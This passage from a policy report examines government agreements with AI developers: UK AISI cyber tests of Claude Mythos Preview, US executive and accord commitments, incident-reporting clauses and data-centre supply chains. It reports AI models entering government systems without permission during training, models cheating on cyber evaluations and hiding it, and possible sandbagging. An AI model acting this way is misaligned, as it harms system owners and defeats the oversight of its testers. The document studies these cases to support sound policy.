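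Open testing lets other scientists find mistakes and lets allied governments compare results. De Mooy suggests a compromise taken from export controls. For decades, officials published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered a review but kept their assessment methods secret. Under an AI agreement, officials could publish which categories of ability count as dangerous and keep the test questions secret.

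### Feedback, fixes and retests

Test results are most useful to a company while it can still change the model. Private feedback gives it time to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it, while publication informs customers and puts pressure on a company that is slow to make repairs. Software security researchers often tell the maker first and publish later. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far that practice suits AI safeguards. An agreement could set a period for repairs, after which the institute publishes a summary without the attack method.

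The company may respond by retraining the model, adding filters or monitoring, or releasing it to fewer people. Leaving the decision to the company keeps the agreement voluntary and relies on the engineers who know the product best. Agreeing on possible outcomes beforehand makes it harder to ignore a bad result. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes for government reviews, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay while more evidence comes in, or restriction under a named law.

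Both sets of American agreements also cover testing after release. Retesting on a fixed date is easy to verify, but the company may change the model the week after. Retesting after every significant change catches more but depends on the company reporting the change. Testers could run a short set of tests after each reported change and the full set once or twice a year.

### A British test: Claude Mythos Preview

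The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of task. One is "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. UK AISI ran an average of five attempts, with up to 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this cap limited how long the model could work.

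The harder tasks took place on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must link many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computing part of that range, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems.

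UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The score may therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company and understate what an attacker with more money could do.

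The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Range | Earlier version | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

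Anyone who had read only the original results would have believed that the second range was beyond the model.

### What a few runs can rule out

Part of that change may be luck. When a model fails every attempt in a small test, its true success rate can still be quite high. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

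*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so a true rate of up to about 26% remains possible. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 45% |
| 10 | About 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

For 30 or more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

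A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A test result of no successes in 30 runs is therefore weak reassurance if a single success would do serious harm.

UK AISI's post did not state how many times the earlier version attempted Cooling Tower. If it was 10, as on The Last Ones, the earlier version could have had a true success rate of 26%, close to the 30% that the newer checkpoint achieved. The results on The Last Ones are also uncertain. Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The newer version is probably better, but because these ranges overlap, the completions alone do not prove it. The average number of steps completed is useful because it includes progress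 made in failed attempts.

Each additional attempt adds to the cost of testing. Ruling out a 1% success rate on The Last Ones could take 299 attempts at up to 100 million tokens each, or about 30 billion tokens. UK AISI has published optstop, a tool that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. An agreement could use the same principle by reserving more runs for tasks where a success would change the decision to release.

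The calculation also applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that fails three hundred times with a small token budget might still succeed with a larger one. It might also be "sandbagging", or performing worse than it can. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the order to the AI model Mythos. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a group of trusted partners since April because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

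*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. In the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a company can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

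Under the order, those 30 days come before companies "release such models to other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. Press reports differ on this point. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* places the 30 days before release to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* opens with "any wider release" but later refers to other trusted partners. If a company plans to give partners a model on 1 July, the government may have it from 1 June. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model in August or never.

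"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still satisfy the wording. The order does not require the company to wait for a result. It also does not address companies that release a model publicly without a partner stage.

The order covers less than the CAISI agreements. Its benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so American testing for biological and chemical risks or loss of control still depends mainly on those agreements. It does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

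Outsiders cannot check whether the framework closes any of these gaps. A White House official said the government had completed it by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments as an unknown. This matters particularly to Britain, whose institute depends on early access to American models.

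The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, but events that summer made its framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies now cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company is not entirely free to withhold a model when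 it knows the government can take its product off the market.

### How testing goes wrong

Late access can make a model look safer than it is, because testers with three days instead of three weeks will make fewer attempts with smaller token budgets, and so are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Neither NIST release on the American agreements mentions a minimum testing period. An agreement can set one and require the institute to state how many days it had whenever it reports a result, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a finding of "no serious risk".

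Even a thorough test may not apply to the released model, because developers keep training up to release and afterwards, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. An agreement should therefore require the company to identify the tested version and report later changes. Proving that the tested and released models match is a separate technical problem. Freezing the model during testing would avoid part of the difficulty but delay fixes, including those for problems the testers had just found. A short retest of the final version is usually a better compromise.

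Models can distort test results by cheating, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get credit for a skill it does not have. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so testers have to examine the record of what the model did. Late access may not leave them enough time for this.

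A good test also achieves little if the company can ignore it. NIST describes the aim of the 2026 agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and nothing in either NIST release obliges a company to fix a problem or delay a launch. The improvements of September 2025 show that companies do sometimes act on findings, but they are less likely to when a fix would be expensive or a rival is about to release a competing model. Governments may not be able to get companies to promise a delay, but they can more easily ask for a written reply to each serious finding before release. A named executive would sign the reply, which would state what the company changed or why it changed nothing. The company would still make the decision.

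## Safety: incident reports, internal controls and audits

Outside testers see a model for a limited time and on tasks they have chosen. The company's own staff run it every day, often in unreleased versions, so they are usually the first who could notice dangerous behavior. Some safety commitments therefore cover how a company monitors its models, who checks that the monitoring works, and whom the company tells when something goes wrong.

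### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

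Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal checking team: these staff find out whether the controls and monitoring work, and see that someone fixes any faults.
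- An outside auditor or evaluator: someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
- An independent board committee: directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company deals with the problems.

Suppose a company's internal controls include an alarm that sounds when a model in training contacts an unapproved website. The checking team could set it off on purpose to see whether anyone responds, and the auditor could repeat the test or inspect the records. The board committee would read both reports and ask questions such as why the alarm had been off for a week.

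The accord is clear about who acts and fairly clear about what they do. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the four layers have no dates or amounts, and a company could satisfy parts of them without changing anything. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out.

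The Accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the companies write their standards separately in response, each will be audited against its own rules.

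### The dates set in December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatory companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on deadlines for parts of the Accord. The table is based on the White House statement as reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Step | What outsiders can check | What stays undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Whether the company made an announcement | How detailed it must be and when the controls start |
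| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Whether the company names a team and its head | Its size and powers, and whether an existing team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether a named auditor confirms the appointment | The auditor's independence, scope and access, and publication of its findings |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the standards exist, if the company publishes them | Who decides what the minimum is |
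| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The date of the meeting, if the company discloses it | Which directors count as independent and what they must conclude |

Only the announcement is necessarily public. A company could complete the other four steps in private and state that it had done so. The wording also differs in strength. The companies "committed to" having the standards but "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company whose committee first meets in February could still say that it had aimed for January.

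The auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may have nothing to audit against when it starts work. The board committee may have to review compliance on the same day the standards take effect. The January meeting would be too early to show that the controls work, though it can show that the committee exists.

### Choosing and using the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Companies commonly choose and pay their own financial auditors, and this does not make the audits worthless, but an agreement can add protection. The board committee could hire the auditor for a fixed term, dismiss it only for stated reasons, and bar it from selling the company other services. Governments may also be able to rely on new state laws. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to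 Crowell & Moring.

The Accord and the December statement give the outsider different jobs. Under the Accord, the outsider assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", while the December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An audit of controls might find that every alarm works but miss that none covers a new kind of behaviour. An evaluator who tests the model might find that behaviour but not learn why the company's staff overlooked it. A drafter should state which job the company is buying, or ask for both.

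How much outside evaluators can find depends on their access. Those who visit once a year rely on documents the company selects. Evaluators embedded in the company, with their own access to its logs, could follow an incident as it unfolds. But they would work beside the staff they judge and might grow reluctant to criticise them. Fixed-term postings and a right to report directly to the board committee would reduce that risk.

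A company has good reason to keep a full audit report private, since the report may describe unfixed weaknesses. That reason does not apply to a short notice giving the auditor's name, the dates and systems covered, and the number of serious findings still open.

The four layers send problems to the checking team, the auditor and the board, but none requires the company to tell a system's owner when the company's model has entered that system. This gap matters to foreign governments, and closing it requires a separate incident clause.

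### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that provides researchers and others with totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model, which it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

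The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another federal agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Documents tabled in parliament, which form the basis of Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), give the sequence that followed in Australian time:

- 19 June, about 4–5am: the model enters the portal. It was still 18 June in the United States.
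- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September, 2.42am: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12pm: agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the weakness exists.

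The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The case is still a useful test for an incident clause because its dates are unusually well documented.

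### The delay under a 72-hour rule

The email on 10 September came 84 days after the break-in on 18 June. OpenAI had no record of the incident for up to the first 55 days, then had one for at least 29 days before it told the agency. The deadline under a 72-hour rule depends on which event starts the 72 hours.

| Clock starts | Notice due | Lateness on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| When the model enters the system (18 June) | 21 June | 81 days |
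| When the company records the incident (by 12 August) | 15 August | 26 days |
| When the company finishes investigating | No fixed date | Not late if the investigation was still running |

The most sensible time to start the reporting deadline is when the company becomes aware of the break-in, and by that measure OpenAI was 26 days late. Counting from the break-in itself would punish a company for failing to report something it did not know about. If the count began at the end of the investigation, the company could set its own deadline. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

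Even so, notice given on time, on 15 August, would have reached Australia 58 days after the break-in. Most of the delay came from slow detection, which a reporting deadline cannot fix. OpenAI has since introduced real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training makes unauthorised contact with the internet, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. An agreement needs both such monitoring and a reporting deadline. Australia's own defences also failed to detect the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

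### Whether OpenAI had to give notice

No published agreement seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Australia in December 2025, but described the programme as work with local partners on infrastructure, skills and the country's AI industry. Australia's published MOUs with AI developers are with Anthropic and Microsoft. A confidential contract could require OpenAI to report, so the public record is not conclusive.

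Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had been trying to find a standard for "our voluntary actions", The News International reported. The incident broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but police have not examined whether it did. They told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

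An MOU like Anthropic's would not have helped, because none of its nine operative clauses covers incidents and its promise of "technical exchanges" would not have required a company to send a warning by a set date.

### What an incident clause needs

The trigger is the event that starts the duty. It has to include events involving models in training and internal testing, because a clause covering only released products would have missed the Medicare case. It also has to define how serious an event must be. OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian organisations, and two possible triggers would treat them differently. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's account, as relayed by IT-Online.

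| Organisation | What the models did | "Confirmed unauthorised access" | "Any attempt to get round an access control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files | Yes | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey totals | Unclear | Arguable |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Got settings and logs through a public mapping tool | Unclear | Arguable |
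| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public data; failed to get past access controls | No | Yes |

The wider trigger would produce more unimportant reports, but it would also alert governments to failed attempts. In June, the failed attempt came shortly before the successful one. In the two unclear cases, the system's owner can judge better than the company whether access was allowed, so the company should report when in doubt.

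The reporting deadline should run from when the company first has reason to suspect an incident. A start date tied to a written record would be easier to prove, but it would give staff a reason not to write things down. The clause should state whether an automatic alarm counts as a reason to suspect. If it does not, an alarm could go unread for two months without the deadline starting to run.

The recipient should be a named office staffed at all hours. OpenAI's email sat in the public inbox for about 35 hours, which would have used nearly half of a 72-hour period. Two of the four affected organisations belong to state governments, so the clause should also specify who informs the states.

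The notice must give the recipient enough information to act. OpenAI's email usefully explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password, and it offered a briefing and evidence. But its subject was a "security vulnerability", and The News International says the company treated the matter as a technical issue. The notice should state prominently that an AI model entered the system, along with the dates, the data it reached and what the company still does not know.

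Follow-up matters because early accounts contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its later account, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the model retrieved from Services Australia. An agency that relied only on the email might have seen no need to change its credentials. The clause should therefore require prompt corrections as well as a final report.

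### Waiting for the facts

Companies have legitimate reasons not to report everything immediately. An early notice may be wrong or incomplete, and a company searching through billions of runs will find many events that turn out to be harmless. If details of an unfixed weakness leak, they can also help attackers.

At Anthropic's press conference in Singapore on 14 October 2026, Michael Sellitto, its head of policy for the Asia-Pacific, said the company was committed to sharing information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, according to Koh. He was responding partly to K. Shanmugam, a senior Singaporean minister, who had called on frontier laboratories to share such information promptly. Sellitto's commitment has no deadline and lets Anthropic decide what is responsible, so OpenAI might have said that its own conduct in August met the same standard.

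Governments want prompt reports because they cannot fix a weakness they do not know about. The weakness in the Medicare portal was still there when staff checked in September, so other attackers could have used it during the weeks when OpenAI knew of the incident and the agency did not. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time it usually takes attackers to exploit a weakness after it is discovered from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If he is right, even a 72-hour wait is too long when the weakness is still open.

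The governments' case is stronger, at least for a private first notice. Such a notice does not reveal the weakness to the public, and the company can say which facts are uncertain. Four weeks of further work also did not prevent the apparent error about credentials. Kwon accepted this at the October hearing, saying "It is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, The News International reported, so a short deadline seems workable.

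Publication is a separate decision, and governments may also want time before it happens. According to Information Age, the tabled documents show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A clause can require private notice within days and allow weeks for public notice.

### Australia's plans and a clause for the meantime

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Some headlines overstated this as a decision to make reporting mandatory. The published review creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

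The Australian government is also considering whether to require safety controls throughout a model's development and to make companies accept independent evaluation, according to Guardian reporting cited in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. Companies that report incidents on time may get some protection from penalties. That would help because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason to look less hard for incidents.

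A government without such a law can put the duty in an agreement. In the clause below, the numbers are again placeholders.

> If the company has reason to suspect that one of its models, including a model in training or internal testing, has entered or tried to enter a computer system in Australia without permission, it will notify the national cyber security duty desk within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the weakness may still be open. An automatic alarm counts as a reason to suspect. The notice will name the system, the model and a contact available at all hours, give the dates, describe what the model did and what data it reached, and list what the company does not yet know. The desk will inform the system's owner and Australia's AI Safety Institute within 12 hours. The company will send weekly updates, correct any error within 24 hours of finding it, and deliver a final report within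 60 days. The government will publish the dates of the incident and the notice once the owner has closed the weakness, and in any case within 90 days.

The clause gives the government duties as well, because a warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. Publishing both dates would also let outsiders work out how long the company took.

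## Supply chain security: chips, energy and data centres

Anthropic's MOUs with Britain and Australia both use the words "supply chain", but neither contains a measure against theft, tampering or a cut in supply. The British MOU, published by DSIT, refers to "securing the supply chain for advanced AI". "Securing" could mean protecting the supply chain or just obtaining enough chips and power, and the rest of the document doesn't make clear which.

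In the Australian MOU, the heading "Promoting supply chain security" covers only the forecasting clause, 4.1. In its web summary of the MOU, the Australian Government omits "supply chain" and more accurately describes Anthropic's task as helping to "understand future infrastructure needs".

Network companies take years to build power lines, so they benefit from an early forecast of where a developer will want a large electricity supply. But a forecast does not protect against theft, sabotage or a foreign government blocking a shipment.

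### From chip to operator

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). One company designs the chip, another usually manufactures it, and others build it into servers. The servers go into a data centre, which needs electricity and a grid connection large enough to carry it. The data centre's operator often rents the computing power to AI developers.

| Link | Main threat | Measures that answer it |
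|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | A government cuts off exports of chips or the materials for them | Several suppliers, spare stock, agreements between governments |
| Servers and shipping | Someone diverts chips to a banned buyer or tampers with a server on the way | A register of serial numbers, sealed transport, inspection on arrival |
| Power supply | Shortages or sudden price rises | New generation, storage, long-term contracts |
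| Grid connection | A late connection or an outage | A dated connection contract, a second line, backup power on site |
| Data centre | Intruders, fire, loss of cooling water | Access controls, backup cooling, a second site |
| Operator | A hostile owner takes control, or the operator rents chips to a banned customer | Checks on owners and customers, notice of any sale |

Governments already worry about chip diversion and export cut-offs. By mid-November 2026 President Trump had authorised three crackdowns that year on companies suspected of illegally moving Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* Washington was also pressing China, which dominates the supply of rare earth metals, to export more of them to the United States and allies such as Japan.

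A banned buyer can also get access to chips by renting time on them. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), the US Commerce Department released a rule on 15 November aimed at companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern" that use advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A data centre operator could therefore have a security problem because of its customers, even if its building is fully secure.

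AI developers control few of these links. When Anthropic signed the Australian MOU, for example, it was renting data centre space outside the United States from other operators. A supply chain clause in an agreement with such a developer applies to the data centre only through the developer's contract with the operator. Drafters can ask the developer to put specific duties in that contract, such as keeping a register of chips and giving notice of a change of owner, and to confirm that it has done so.

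### Pax Silica

Governments have tried to address the upstream part of the supply chain through agreements with each other. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. On 15 November 2026 some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

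Press reports disagree on how many governments signed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives nine. The State Department's statement, reproduced with the declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists ten: the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The number may have grown since, because UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

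Larger signatory counts usually refer to the original Pax Silica Declaration. Seven countries signed it in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A government can therefore belong to Pax Silica without having signed the November text.

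The November declaration defines "sensitive technologies" as the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It defines "critical infrastructure" as including ports, transport, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories affirm that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and security and resilience.

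The declaration contains no requests or requirements for companies and few for governments, since the words "will" and "shall" appear nowhere in the text and the working groups have no deadline. Some reports made it sound firmer. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories say they will work together to stop theft and smuggling. The closest line in the declaration reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce each country's own policies.

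Any effects on companies will come through those national policies. A data centre operator in Singapore has no duty under the declaration, but Singapore and the United States might share information about the operator's customers and enforce their export rules more strictly. The declaration's definitions may also help people drafting MOUs. Britain and Australia have both signed it, so they could use its two categories to define "supply chain" in an agreement with a developer, though they would still have to add the measures themselves.

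### What Australia expects of data centres

The Australian MOU's most useful supply chain content is in clause 3.3, outside the supply chain heading. The clause refers to the government's expectations for data centres. These cover large facilities, including shared sites and the "AI factories" that provide large-scale computing, but not small installations or a company's own on-site servers.

The first expectation, on the national interest, covers physical security. Operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for threats and disruptions, and limit physical and digital access to authorised people. These aims are sensible, but an operator could meet them with anything from a locked door and a password to armed guards and biometric checks. An agreement could make them testable by naming a security standard and requiring an inspection against it.

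The energy expectation is more detailed. Operators should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, use less power at peak times and share consumption data where appropriate. "Offset" could mean matching demand over a year or hour by hour. A data centre that draws a steady 50 megawatts (MW) uses 438,000 megawatt-hours a year (50 × 8,760 hours). A 200 MW solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would generate the same amount over the year, but nothing at night, when the data centre would still need 50 MW from another source. Annual matching helps with emissions and perhaps prices, but protection against a shortage requires supply at the hour of need. A drafter who wants that protection should ask for hourly matching or a stated amount of storage.

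Operators should also pay their share of water infrastructure costs and be able to withstand interruptions to the water supply. Withstanding interruptions matters for security because many data centres use water for cooling.

The five expectations cover hardware in the least detail. Providers of large-scale computing should "invest in Australian supply chains", but none of the expectations covers where chips come from, whether anyone has tampered with them or who may rent them, so a company could meet all five and install uninspected servers.

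Federal regulators also consider resilience and national security when deciding which proposals to prioritise. According to the Australian Government, ministers also want the expectations to guide local decisions in each state and territory. Federal priority is worth less if a state has not approved the site. Industry groups broadly welcomed the document but warned of gaps in how it would work, as IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026) reported the day after publication.

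### Britain's plans and the Stargate pause

OpenAI's MOU with Britain, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published, includes a section on infrastructure. Under it, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to deliver the priorities in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. This "may include exploring" a part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres, and the two sides "may also explore" research infrastructure. The only firm commitment is to look for routes, which OpenAI could meet with a short list of ideas.

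The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, says the partnership included plans to "explore investing" in data centres, but the MOU does not mention investment.

Two months later, in September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK. OpenAI would "explore offtake" (consider buying the use) of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, possibly rising to 31,000 over time. The only site they named was Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI paused the project in spring 2026. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that, at that point, nobody had applied for planning permission to add data centre capacity at Cobalt Park or started building it.

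OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for pausing its UK Stargate project. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that these concerns were real but unlikely to be the only reasons, since the company was preparing to sell shares and had reason to avoid risk. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* fits his reading, noting that OpenAI was not planning to expand its main Stargate data centre in Texas either.

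The pause did not break the MOU. OpenAI's spokesperson used the same verb as the MOU, saying "We continue to explore Stargate UK", in ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was delivering on its MOU commitments to bring AI into public services. That may be true, but those commitments are in a different section of the agreement from the one on infrastructure.

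### How to check an infrastructure promise

An announced data centre becomes a working one through a series of steps, most of which leave a record.

| Step | Record | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning consent | The planning authority's decision | Consent allows building but does not require it |
| Grid contract | An accepted connection offer with a size, date and type | The date can move, and some contracts let the network limit supply |
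| Megawatts energised | The network company's confirmation that the connection is live, then meter readings | A live connection can feed an empty hall |
| Chips installed | Delivery records and a count on site | The chips may be older models or switched off |
| Share for domestic users | Contracts and reports of actual use | A "sovereign" site may serve mainly foreign customers |

The type of grid contract matters because a company could truthfully announce a 50 MW connection that provides much less in its first year. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid in London and south-east England, can offer connections that grow in stages, that it manages in real time, or that follow an agreed daily pattern, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*.

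A place in the queue for a grid connection is even weaker evidence that a data centre will be built. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* cites a Financial Times count of 315 British data centre projects waiting for connections, with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts. Britain's total peak electricity demand is about 45 gigawatts, so many of those projects will probably never be built.

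### Loughton, from announcement to power

Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton in Essex was one of the most prominent British projects. Nscale pledged £2 billion for it in 2025, and Microsoft said it would build the country's largest supercomputer in partnership with Nscale. Microsoft's contribution was part of the $30 billion it said it would invest in Britain from 2025 to 2028.

The site of Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, according to Guardian reporting cited by IBTimes UK. Nscale expected that month to open the data centre by the end of the year (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). On 18 October the Telegraph reported that the site would not be connected to the grid until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out of the project.

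| Measure | Announced | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main customer | Microsoft, taking 50 MW | None |
| Grid connection | End of 2026 | Early to mid-2030s |
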